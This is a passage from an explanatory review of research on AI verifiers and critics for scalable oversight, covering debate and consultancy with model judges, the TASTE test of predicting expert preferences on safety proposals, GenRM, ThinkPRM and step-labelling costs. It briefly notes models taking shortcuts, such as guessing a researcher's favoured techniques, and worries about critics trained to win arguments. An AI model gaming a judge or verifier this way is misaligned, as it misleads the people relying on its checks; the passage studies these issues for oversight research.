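| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solve rates | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
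| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. These figures are probably percentages of all verdicts, because a ten-point fall among the wrong solutions alone would be too small to produce the reported rise in F1. If so, the judge accepted seven to ten fewer wrong solutions for every hundred solutions it judged. In reinforcement learning, reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind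 it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Advocacy without a critic had made judges more willing to accept solutions of every kind. A critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail or an example grid that the proposed rule didn't fit. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject too many correct solutions when it saw only the solution, so its largest change was to accept more of them.

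The size of the gain depends partly on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more robust. They didn't repeat the logic tasks with the simpler prompt, so the other two large gains may also shrink with it.

Extra argument, however, made almost no difference. In the pairings where debate helped, judges that saw only the opening positions gave the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. Adding a second independent advocate also didn't close the gap with debate on the code tasks where Elasky and colleagues tried it. A developer labelling solutions can therefore ask for one solution and one independent critique, without rebuttals, which makes the method considerably cheaper. The team did not train any models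 on the resulting verdicts, so rebuttals might still help in training.

The transcripts also had an unplanned use. They showed that some tests in BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, didn't match the written specification, and the team built a corrected version. A critique can therefore reveal a faulty answer key, which a program that only compares answers can't do.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

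Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the critic-judge pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

They measured the critic's advantage by comparing the macro-F1 of its agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was clearly ahead in the three successful pairings. In the other two, it was slightly behind the judge with gpt-oss and only 0.7 points ahead with the smaller Qwen models.

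The more familiar comparison, between a model's ability to check solutions and its ability to produce them, did not predict which judges benefited. The stronger model was better at checking in all five pairings, where it solved 60–74% of tasks and scored 76–91% as a checker, but not all five judges benefited. The relevant comparison is between how well the critic and the judge check solutions, since a critic adds nothing to a judge that already checks equally well.

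To see whether judges tested the critic's claims, the team used a questionnaire to review their written responses, including whether the judge had derived anything for itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so about as often with a critic as without one. With gpt-oss as the judge, the rate fell from 82% without a critic to 31% in the full debate, and to 16% when it saw only the opening positions. The smaller Qwen judge also checked less with a critic, because, like gpt-oss, it treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise.

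This second condition is harder to establish than the first. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one holds. The judges in the successful pairings also scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. Copying the critic's decisions would have worked about as well, so it is unclear what the judges' checking added to the score.

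These critics had no training in persuasion, and most of their errors were failures to object to a wrong solution, so a judge could trust them fairly safely. Checking their critiques would matter more if they had learned to win arguments or often invented flaws. A judge might not be able to trust a critic as safely if a developer had trained it for months on the judge's approval.

Five pairings is also a very small sample. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and note that both conditions may just reflect how capable the models are. They suggest that developers measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on their own tasks before relying on a critic. They also cite 2025 experiments in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed difference in skill, but the success rate in every game declined as the overseen system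 grew stronger, which is a further reason to repeat the measurements with each new generator.

All the judges in the 2026 experiment were models. Human judges may behave differently, though a person with 200 critiques to read could easily start summarising them too. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard questions about a text. Critiques did help the labellers and contractors at OpenAI, but nobody in those studies had to judge work beyond their own ability.

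### Research proposals, where experts are the answer key

Elasky and colleagues would eventually like to use critics on experimental designs and research ideas, where a critic's advantage is much harder to measure because no test suite exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure something close to that advantage by testing how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

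The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them, and the team selected from these and added others to reach 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed disagreements and revised their scores.

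The schedule allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, which comes to ten minutes per proposal for each researcher and about 90 hours in all. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals, or roughly one pair per hour of expert time, and some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. OSReward took 47 minutes per recording and produced verdicts on events that had actually happened, while TASTE produced opinions on which of two plans was better.

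Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement was 49% overall but 68% for preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence, so discussion alone doesn't explain the higher figure. The 68% rests on 65 comparisons. Exchanging reasons seems to have helped mainly where someone ended up sure of the answer.

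To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with the label on 77% of these pairs. The estimate is indirect because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

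The team tested 19 models on 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and almost all the models were within that range. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time.

Some signs suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it matched only about four of the other 18 labels, far fewer than by guessing, which suggests a consistent bias.

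The models were probably biased towards proposals that answered the question closely, although they and the researchers had been instructed not to concentrate on this. Judging by the models' short written justifications, the question appeared to drive their choice in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same one. When the team removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those pairs. Models given examples of past preferences often used another shortcut, noting which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like and choosing accordingly. Using these justifications as synthetic rationales would teach a verifier to guess researchers' preferences.

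Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so it could easily have missed a small advantage.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the experts or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion, and the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. If the labels partly reflect first impressions, a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from a bad model.

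Under Elasky and colleagues' first condition, a critic with Fable 5's score should not help a judge as good as these researchers, so a developer has little reason to replace their explanations with the critic's. The critic might still help with particular points. Baig and colleagues studied the recorded discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A critic could quote the misread sentence or name the earlier paper, and the researcher could confirm either in a minute.

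Critiques are less likely to settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments can resolve some disputes about whether a technique works, but checking judgements against their results is expensive. Each proposal that Baig and colleagues started from called for one or two researchers, four months and up to $15,000 a month of computing.

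## GenRM: rationales written by a model that is shown a correct solution

OpenAI's critics still learned from critiques that people wrote or compared. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the need for this human work on problems that have an answer key. One language model writes solutions, then consults a correct solution while writing rationales for them. A smaller model learns to produce similar rationales without seeing the correct solution. The team named the method GenRM, short for generative reward model ("reward model" is another term for a verifier). Other developers have since trained many verifiers on synthetic rationales.

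### Making the training data

The team started with about 7,200 training problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that includes the one about Tim's cable bill. The procedure has five steps.

1. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from 2023, writes 50 solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The team keeps at most 16 of each kind per problem.
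3. Gemini 1.0 Pro receives the problem, one of these solutions and a reference solution headed "Expected Answer". Its instructions are to grade the solution step by step like a maths teacher, use the expected answer to find any wrong step, and finish with "Yes" or "No".
4. A program discards every rationale whose verdict disagrees with the label.
5. The verifier, a smaller model from Google's Gemma series, learns to write the remaining rationales from the problem and the solution alone. It gets no reference solution in training because it won't have one in use.

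Any model-written solution with the right final answer can serve as the reference, so people supply only the problems and answer keys. Each key can be reused for up to 32 solutions, with several rationales per solution.

That allows at most 230,400 solutions, or about 920,000 rationales at four per solution. The real number must be lower, because Gemini 1.0 Pro got 73% of such problems right and would rarely have produced 16 wrong solutions to an easy one. *Cost-of-Pass* estimated that a person solving one grade-school problem costs $2–3.50. At that rate, one human rationale for each of 230,400 solutions would cost $460,000 to $810,000. A developer with a new generator can also repeat the procedure without hiring anyone, which removes most of the expense of relabelling.

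### Training and scoring

The verifier learns by predicting the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in each training example. For a set D of examples, each with an input x and a target text y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the loss is

loss(D) = −average over D of [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is high when the model finds the example's wording improbable, and training reduces it. For a verification example, x is the problem and the solution, and the target text is the rationale, the yes-or-no question and the verdict.

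Zhang and colleagues added a second kind of example, in which the model learns to write correct solutions itself:

total loss = loss(verification examples) + λ × loss(correct solutions)

For grade-school mathematics, GenRM used a weight λ of 1/4 on practice at solving problems. This practice made the verifier better at checking, but too much of it made checking worse. Practice at checking also improved the model's solutions.

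During training, every token in the rationale counts as much as the verdict. If a rationale contains a false statement, the model learns to imitate it, so the quality of the training rationales matters even when all the verdicts are right.

When the trained verifier writes K rationales for a solution, the averaged score is

score = (1/K) × [p(Yes | rationale 1) + … + p(Yes | rationale K)]

Most of the experiments used K = 32. Averaging smooths out mistakes in individual rationales, which were evidently common. One printed rationale correctly finds an arithmetic slip in a solution about the equation of a line, but the solution's average score was 0.438, so many other rationales must have missed the slip. A correct solution to a problem about losing weight scored only 0.513. Such scores do little harm in best-of-N selection as long as correct solutions score higher than wrong ones to the same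 problem.

### Why filtering on the verdict is weak

A simpler procedure would be to have the model check each solution step by step without a reference solution, then keep the rationales that reach the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues expected this to produce poor rationales, because a model that guesses will be right half the time.

Suppose that a share v of the rationales is sound and always leads to the right verdict, while the rest end in a guess. All the sound rationales survive the filter, and so do half of the others. The sound share among the survivors is

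v / (v + (1 − v)/2)

If 30 rationales in 100 are sound and half of the other 70 pass the filter by luck, 30 of the 65 that remain are sound, or 46%. If 60 in 100 are sound, the share after filtering rises to 75%. For it to reach 95%, about 90% of the rationales would have to be sound before filtering, so a filter can't make up for a poor checker. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of their own rationales was sound before filtering.

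Guesses may also be biased toward one verdict. If a model accepts every solution it is unsure about, its guesses will be right whenever the solution is correct and wrong whenever it is incorrect. At v = 30%, every surviving rejection would then be sound, but only 30% of the surviving approvals would be. A verifier trained on them would learn to find errors well, but also to approve solutions without checking them.

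*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right verdicts come with bad reasons. Its judges compared two responses to a request and picked the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 44%. The formula gives 25% for a judge whose rationales are sound 60% of the time. A critique counted as flawed if its main points differed from those of a human critique, so some of these critiques may have been reasonable but unusual.

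In the same experiments, models solving MATH problems rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because these problems have many possible answers and a guess is seldom right. But a verdict on a solution has only two possible values, so in this respect checking a solution is more like choosing between two responses than solving the problem.

A GenRM verifier produced a rationale of this kind for a problem about two ages. John is 28, and 20 years ago he was twice as old as Jim, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The solution set up the wrong equation and concluded that Jim is 44. The verifier marked the faulty equation and the lines that followed from it as correct, and marked only the last step as wrong. It then worked out the right answer and correctly gave the verdict "No". The verifier wrote this during testing, but a training rationale with the same fault would pass the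 filter.

The labels can be wrong too. If a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, its label is "correct", so the filter discards the rationales that reject it for that reasoning and keeps those that overlook the flaw. The answer-matching program also marks some right answers wrong, and for these the filter would keep only rationales that make mistaken objections. Zhang and colleagues therefore added another rule, which they describe only in an appendix. They used a solution only if more than half of its rationales agreed with its label, which limits the damage from wrong labels without anyone having to read the solution.

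Further training on verdicts can make the reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the better of two sets of advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons, including that the length limit had been broken. o3-mini matched none, and praised the winning set for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. Training judges on verdicts alone lowered their agreement with human reasons. Rewarding a judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were good raised it from 25% to 37%.

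### What the reference solution changes

With a reference solution, the model can check another solution without first solving the problem itself. On Tim's problem, the reference has 16 dollars for the bundle where the solution being checked has 8, so the model only has to explain the difference. This should raise v, the share of sound rationales.

It also makes the filter less useful. A model that can compare 42 with 34 will reach the right verdict almost every time, whether or not it has found the mistake. If g is the chance that an unsound rationale has the right verdict, the share of sound rationales after filtering is

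v / (v + g × (1 − v))

A model that guesses has g = 1/2. A reference pushes g towards 1, and at g = 1 the filter removes nothing, so the share stays at v. In the example above, filtering without a reference raised the share from 30% to 46%, so a reference has to raise v above 46% to give better training data.

The reference solutions seem to have helped. Zhang and colleagues trained two verifiers with the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, one on rationales written with a reference solution and one on rationales written without. Choosing among 16 solutions to each test problem, the first got 91.7% of the problems right and the second 87.8%, so the reference removed about a third of the remaining failures. They call the reference crucial, which seems a little strong, because a single attempt by the generator solved 73% and the second verifier achieved most of the gain over that without it.

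Wang, Wang and colleagues found a larger effect from similar help. They asked models whether a critique of two responses was sound, and checked the answers on 49 hand-labelled cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time unaided and 92% when it could compare the main points with a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5-mini went from 49% to 86%. A weak model may therefore be close to useless as a checker on its own but passable with a reliable reference.

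Reference solutions can also mislead. A model with a reference could mark down a valid solution that takes another route, a risk that OpenAI avoided with its human labellers. The reference also affected the finished GenRM verifier, which often writes "Expected Answer" before its own version of a step, although it is given no reference. It has to work out the step itself and can get it wrong. In one case it correctly calculated that a customer with 6 dollars would end up with six scoops of ice cream under a special offer, then gave the expected answer as four.

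Verifiers also improved as the team increased the number of rationales per solution from one to four, and as it increased the number of solutions per problem from 8 to 32. Zhang and colleagues suspect that several rationales for the same solution keep the verifier from memorising the errors in any one of them. A model can write extra rationales at little cost, whereas people would have to be paid for each one.

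### Results in 2024

In the best-known result, Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on GSM8K rose from 73% with one attempt per problem to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier chose the best of 16 attempts. On MATH, the same kind of verifier raised the score from 28% to 44.6% by choosing among 32 attempts, although it was trained only on grade-school problems.

These comparisons make the method look better than it is, because any decent way of choosing among 16 or 32 attempts beats a single one. A fairer comparison is with a verifier that outputs a score without reasons. That verifier needed about 1.2 times as many solutions as GenRM to do as well on GSM8K, and 6.4 times as many on MATH. The team also tested verifiers on four mathematics sets from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, again after training only on grade-school problems.

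| MMLU set | One attempt | Score-only verifier | GenRM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written reasons helped more as the problems moved further from the training material, though the differences are only a few points.

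A program wrote flawless training rationales for two word puzzles. One puzzle was to join the last letters of several words, and a typical step in its rationales was to check whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob". With a small 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as both generator and verifier, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. This suggests that clean rationales are worth having. But if a program can write perfect rationales for a task, a program can also check the solutions without a verifier.

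### No stronger model, but an answer key

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the rationales, so the method needed no stronger model as a teacher. This matters for the most capable models, which have no such teacher. The Gemma verifiers learned from Gemini 1.0 Pro's rationales, yet they chose solutions better than it did when it was simply asked to check them. This is probably because Gemini 1.0 Pro was given reference solutions when it wrote the training rationales, and a program then removed rationales with wrong verdicts. Both steps added information from the answer key that Gemini 1.0 Pro lacked when it checked solutions unaided.

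Without a key, models get much less out of checking their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Their measure is

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

If 60% of a model's solutions are right and 75% of those the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. One explanation is that recent models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

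Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Small open models solved each problem four times, and when the answers differed, a checker could overrule the most common one. Given the same solutions and instructions, a stronger checker raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points on three test sets, while the solver checking itself lowered it by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The solvers judged their own reasoning sound about ten times as often as the independent checker did.

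They also give a condition for when a checker should overrule a vote. The odds of an answer being right are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability of being right. A verdict in favour of the less popular answer has to satisfy

P(verdict | answer right) / P(verdict | answer wrong) > odds of the popular answer / odds of the less popular one

Suppose answers with three votes out of four are right 80% of the time and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 4 and 0.25, so the checker must be more than 16 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A solver that approves nearly everything it writes falls far short of that ratio.

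Unlike GenRM's checkers, these later ones had no special training. So the claim that a stronger model isn't needed holds for writing training rationales when the answers are known. It gives little reason to expect a model can teach itself to check problems whose answers nobody knows.

### How well the experiments fit their motive

These experiments don't test synthetic rationales where models have surpassed people, which is the situation that led Zhang and colleagues to try them. Every safeguard in the procedure relied on an answer key, and the generator solved only 28% of MATH problems, well below what a strong student can do.

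A developer could train a verifier on problems that have answer keys and use it on problems that don't. The move from grade-school to competition mathematics shows that some checking skill carries over to harder problems, but people can solve both kinds of problem. On college mathematics, the solutions the verifier chose were right only 56.1% of the time, and the team could measure this only because the questions had known answers.

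The paper also leaves open whether synthetic rationales are as good as human ones. It says that rationales can come from people or models and that the work explores both, but neither the main text nor the appendices report any experiment with human-written rationales. The only rationales not written by a model are those a program wrote for the word puzzles.

Later work on preferences between responses suggests that human explanations can help. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained two small judges and found that rewarding them for agreeing with human critiques worked better than rewarding verdicts alone. Because such critiques are expensive, they then trained another model on a limited number of them to predict the reward for the remaining examples, and got similar results with much less human writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable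 future. Both teams studied tasks where human opinion sets the standard, so human reasons were bound to be informative. In mathematics, the soundness of a rationale doesn't depend on human opinion, so the case for human writers is weaker as long as there is another way to establish whether a rationale is sound.

### What the checks cost to run

GenRM also moves some of the expense from training to use, because the verifier has to write its reasons every time. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out how much. If a model writes S solutions and V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total computing cost, in units of one solution, is

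C = S × (1 + λV)

(This λ is unrelated to the one in the training loss.) Their trained verifiers could write up to twice as much as the solver, so λ = 2. Sixteen solutions with 32 checks each then take as much compute as 16 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 1,040 solutions without checks. The alternative is to use all the compute to generate solutions and take the most common answer, which needs no checks.

When Singhi and colleagues counted the compute used for checking, voting did better than checking except at large compute budgets. Checking looks more efficient when only the number of solutions is compared. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, checking each solution 32 times matched the performance of voting while using a quarter as many solutions.

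| Model and problems | Compute needed to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |

The two larger models checked solutions without special training. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems.

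Checking overtakes voting mainly because voting stops improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions because further attempts repeated the same common mistakes. A verifier can pick out a right answer that appears only once, so checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A developer with a lot of compute should still add solutions faster than checks. For this model, the best number of solutions grew as C to the power 0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C to the power 0.39, where C is total compute. Ten times the compute therefore means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

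The running cost also depends on the training rationales. Better ones cost more to produce once, but can save money on every later check. In most of these experiments, good results took at least 32 checks per solution because single checks were unreliable. A verifier trained on rationales from GPT-4o, a stronger model that could consult the correct solutions, needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model without that training. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that small models do better by sampling again than by revising their own answers, which also suggests that training makes a verifier useful.

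Careful checking still takes a lot of compute. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports that a verifier for the steps of a mathematical argument wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, about as many as eight and a half attempts at solving it. When eight attempts were put to a vote, 29 of the 35 accepted answers were right (83%). The verifier accepted 105 answers over three runs, and 92 were right (88%), a lead of about five percentage points on a small sample.

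Developers can save compute by checking only doubtful cases. Agrawal and colleagues skipped the check whenever all four answers agreed. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a simple rule sent about 3% of GSM8K solutions for checking and matched the accuracy of more elaborate rules. But letting the model think longer on its first attempt was among the best uses of compute on the mathematics sets, and checking lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on a set of common-sense questions.

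Voting, however, works only with short answers that a program can count. A program can't count proofs this way, so a developer who wants to know which proof is valid has to pay for checking.

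## Rationales from stronger models, and training without rationales

GenRM used one model to write both solutions and rationales, and it filtered the rationales only by their final verdict, so one with bad reasons could pass. A stricter filter compares the rationale's judgement of every step with a known label, but someone has to supply the labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) took them from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. Its verifier, ThinkPRM, trained on 1,000 synthetic rationales, outperformed a verifier trained on all of PRM800K.

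### ThinkPRM

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba that reasons at length before it answers, wrote the rationales. It had to criticise each step of a solution in turn and mark that step "correct" or "incorrect". The team sampled four rationales per solution and kept only those that had a readable label for every step, matched the human label on every step, and were at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped once they had 1,000 rationales, about half of them for solutions with wrong final answers.

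So the rationales were synthetic, but filtering them still required human labels. The 1,000 rationales contain about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. The human work was slightly greater than that, because the filter also needed labels for the rationales it discarded. The saving is still large. *Cost-of-Pass* estimated that paying a person to solve one competition problem costs $7–12. At that rate, labelling 1,000 solutions would cost $7,000–12,000, and labelling the 98,000 in the team's version of PRM800K would cost $690,000 to $1.2 million.

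Step labels make the filter much stricter. In the earlier example, where 30% of rationales were sound and the rest were guesses, filtering on the verdict raised the sound share to 46%. If passing requires identifying the first wrong step out of ten, only about a tenth of the guesses pass, and 81% of the remaining rationales are sound. The improvement applies only to wrong solutions, because when every step is correct, a rationale that approves them all without checking always passes.

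Khalifa and colleagues tested the filter by training the same small model on two larger sets, one of 65,000 rationales whose step labels all matched and one of 128,000 whose final verdicts matched. The smaller set produced a clearly better verifier.

The table shows four models' F1 scores for judging solutions to olympiad problems, before and after training on the 1,000 rationales. Random guessing scores 39.1.

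| Model | Before | After | Unusable outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4%, 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2%, 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3%, 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9%, 15.1% |

Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their checks. Untrained models often kept repeating their reasoning until they ran out of space, or solved the problem themselves without giving a verdict. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Asking the untrained 14-billion-parameter model to name the first wrong step raised its score from 72.8 to 77.7, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training.

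The main comparison was with a verifier that was built on the same 14-billion-parameter model but gave scores without reasons and had learned from 712,000 human labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It also led by 8% on graduate-level physics (about seven of 86 questions) and by 4.5% on programming, although both verifiers had trained only on mathematics. The underlying model could already reason about mathematics, and writing out reasons lets a verifier use that ability, which a verifier that only outputs a score mostly can't do. ThinkPRM's lead therefore doesn't mean that its 8,000 labels held more information than the other verifier's 712,000.

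### The limit on teachers

In ThinkPRM, the teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was a worse checker than the 14-billion-parameter student, at least with this prompt, although developers often describe this kind of training as a strong teacher instructing a weaker student. QwQ-32B-Preview also improved by more than 20 points when it trained on its own rationales. The good rationales were selected using human labels, so they showed better checking than the model did on its own.

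Without human labels, the teacher's ability matters much more. *SCAN* (2025) describes training on a large model's labels as distilling that model's skill at finding errors into a smaller verifier. In two published cases, the verifier gained only part of that skill and scored lower than its teacher on ProcessBench. Duan and colleagues labeled their data with QwQ-32B, which scored 81.6%, and their verifier scored 75.0%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2%, and their verifier scored 46.5%.

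A smaller verifier that is nearly as good as its teacher is still useful because it costs less to run. But a developer who wants to check the strongest model available has no stronger model to copy. QwQ's improvement suggests that the developer can still have the model write rationales and filter them with human labels, though this works only on problems that people can label.

### Three sources of step labels

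Monte Carlo estimation produces step labels without people or a stronger model. A model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many attempts reach the known answer. In the solution to Tim's cable problem, the third step prices the bundle at 8 dollars. If the model continues from there eight times and always adds 8 to 10, no attempt reaches the right answer of 34, and the program labels the step wrong. If any of the eight attempts reaches 34, it labels the step correct.

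This measures whether a model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all eight fail is

(1 − q)⁸

On a hard problem, q might be 10% even after a correct step, and the method then marks that step as wrong 43% of the time. A model might also recover from a wrong step 10% of the time, by noticing the mistake or by luck, and the method then marks that step as correct 57% of the time.

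Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared this method with human labels and with labels from a prompted model, which simply read each solution and judged its steps. They trained a verifier on each kind. The ProcessBench score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes.

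| Source of labels | Solutions | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Repeated completion did best on grade-school problems, but its scores fell sharply on the two olympiad-level sets, as one would expect if the model could rarely finish a hard problem. Only the last two rows use the same solutions, so the human labels' lead could partly reflect which solutions OpenAI chose.

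The last column shows the share of problems solved when the verifier picks one of eight solutions, and the order is reversed. The differences are small, and a simple vote got 66.2%, so none of the three verifiers was worth using for this. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues think the reversal comes from solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A verifier is right to reject them, but best-of-eight selection gives it no credit for doing so. On the ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the verifier trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time on average, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of labels from repeated completion, found it 3.8% of the time. A developer who tested verifiers only by best-of-eight would have picked the labels that produce the verifier worst at exposing bad reasoning.

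The team then kept only solutions for which the prompted model and repeated completion gave the same location for the first error. About 40% remained, and a verifier trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the prompted model's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter verifier was trained on data filtered this way and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a verifier trained on human labels.

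Human labels may have lost that lead because they cover too few problems. Duan and colleagues had QwQ-32B label 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, and the resulting verifier scored 67.3. A verifier trained on the human-labelled PRM800K scored 57.5. PRM800K has several times as many solutions, but they come from at most 12,000 problems. Since a model labelled one set and people labelled the other, the comparison doesn't prove that the number of problems caused the difference.

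### What each label costs

Duan and colleagues estimated the cost of both automatic methods in tokens. Their average solution has 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. A completion from a random step is about half as long as a full solution, so repeated completion takes

8.8 × 8 × 625 / 2 ≈ 22,000 tokens

per solution. QwQ-32B wrote about 1,920 tokens to judge one, less than a tenth as many. Wang, Wang and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro at $15 per million tokens, and at that price the two methods cost about 33 cents and 3 cents per solution, against $7–12 for a person. Token counts exaggerate the gap between the two methods if a small model writes the completions. A 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly a fifth as much computation per token as a 32-billion-parameter judge, which would shrink the judge's advantage from elevenfold to about two and a half.

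Repeated completion also takes less computation if fewer steps are tested. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier system, OmegaPRM, that uses binary search. OmegaPRM tests the middle step first. If some completions from that step succeed, the first error must come later. Otherwise, it must be at that step or earlier. Each test halves the range left to search, so a nine-step solution needs about four tests instead of nine. However, one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half.

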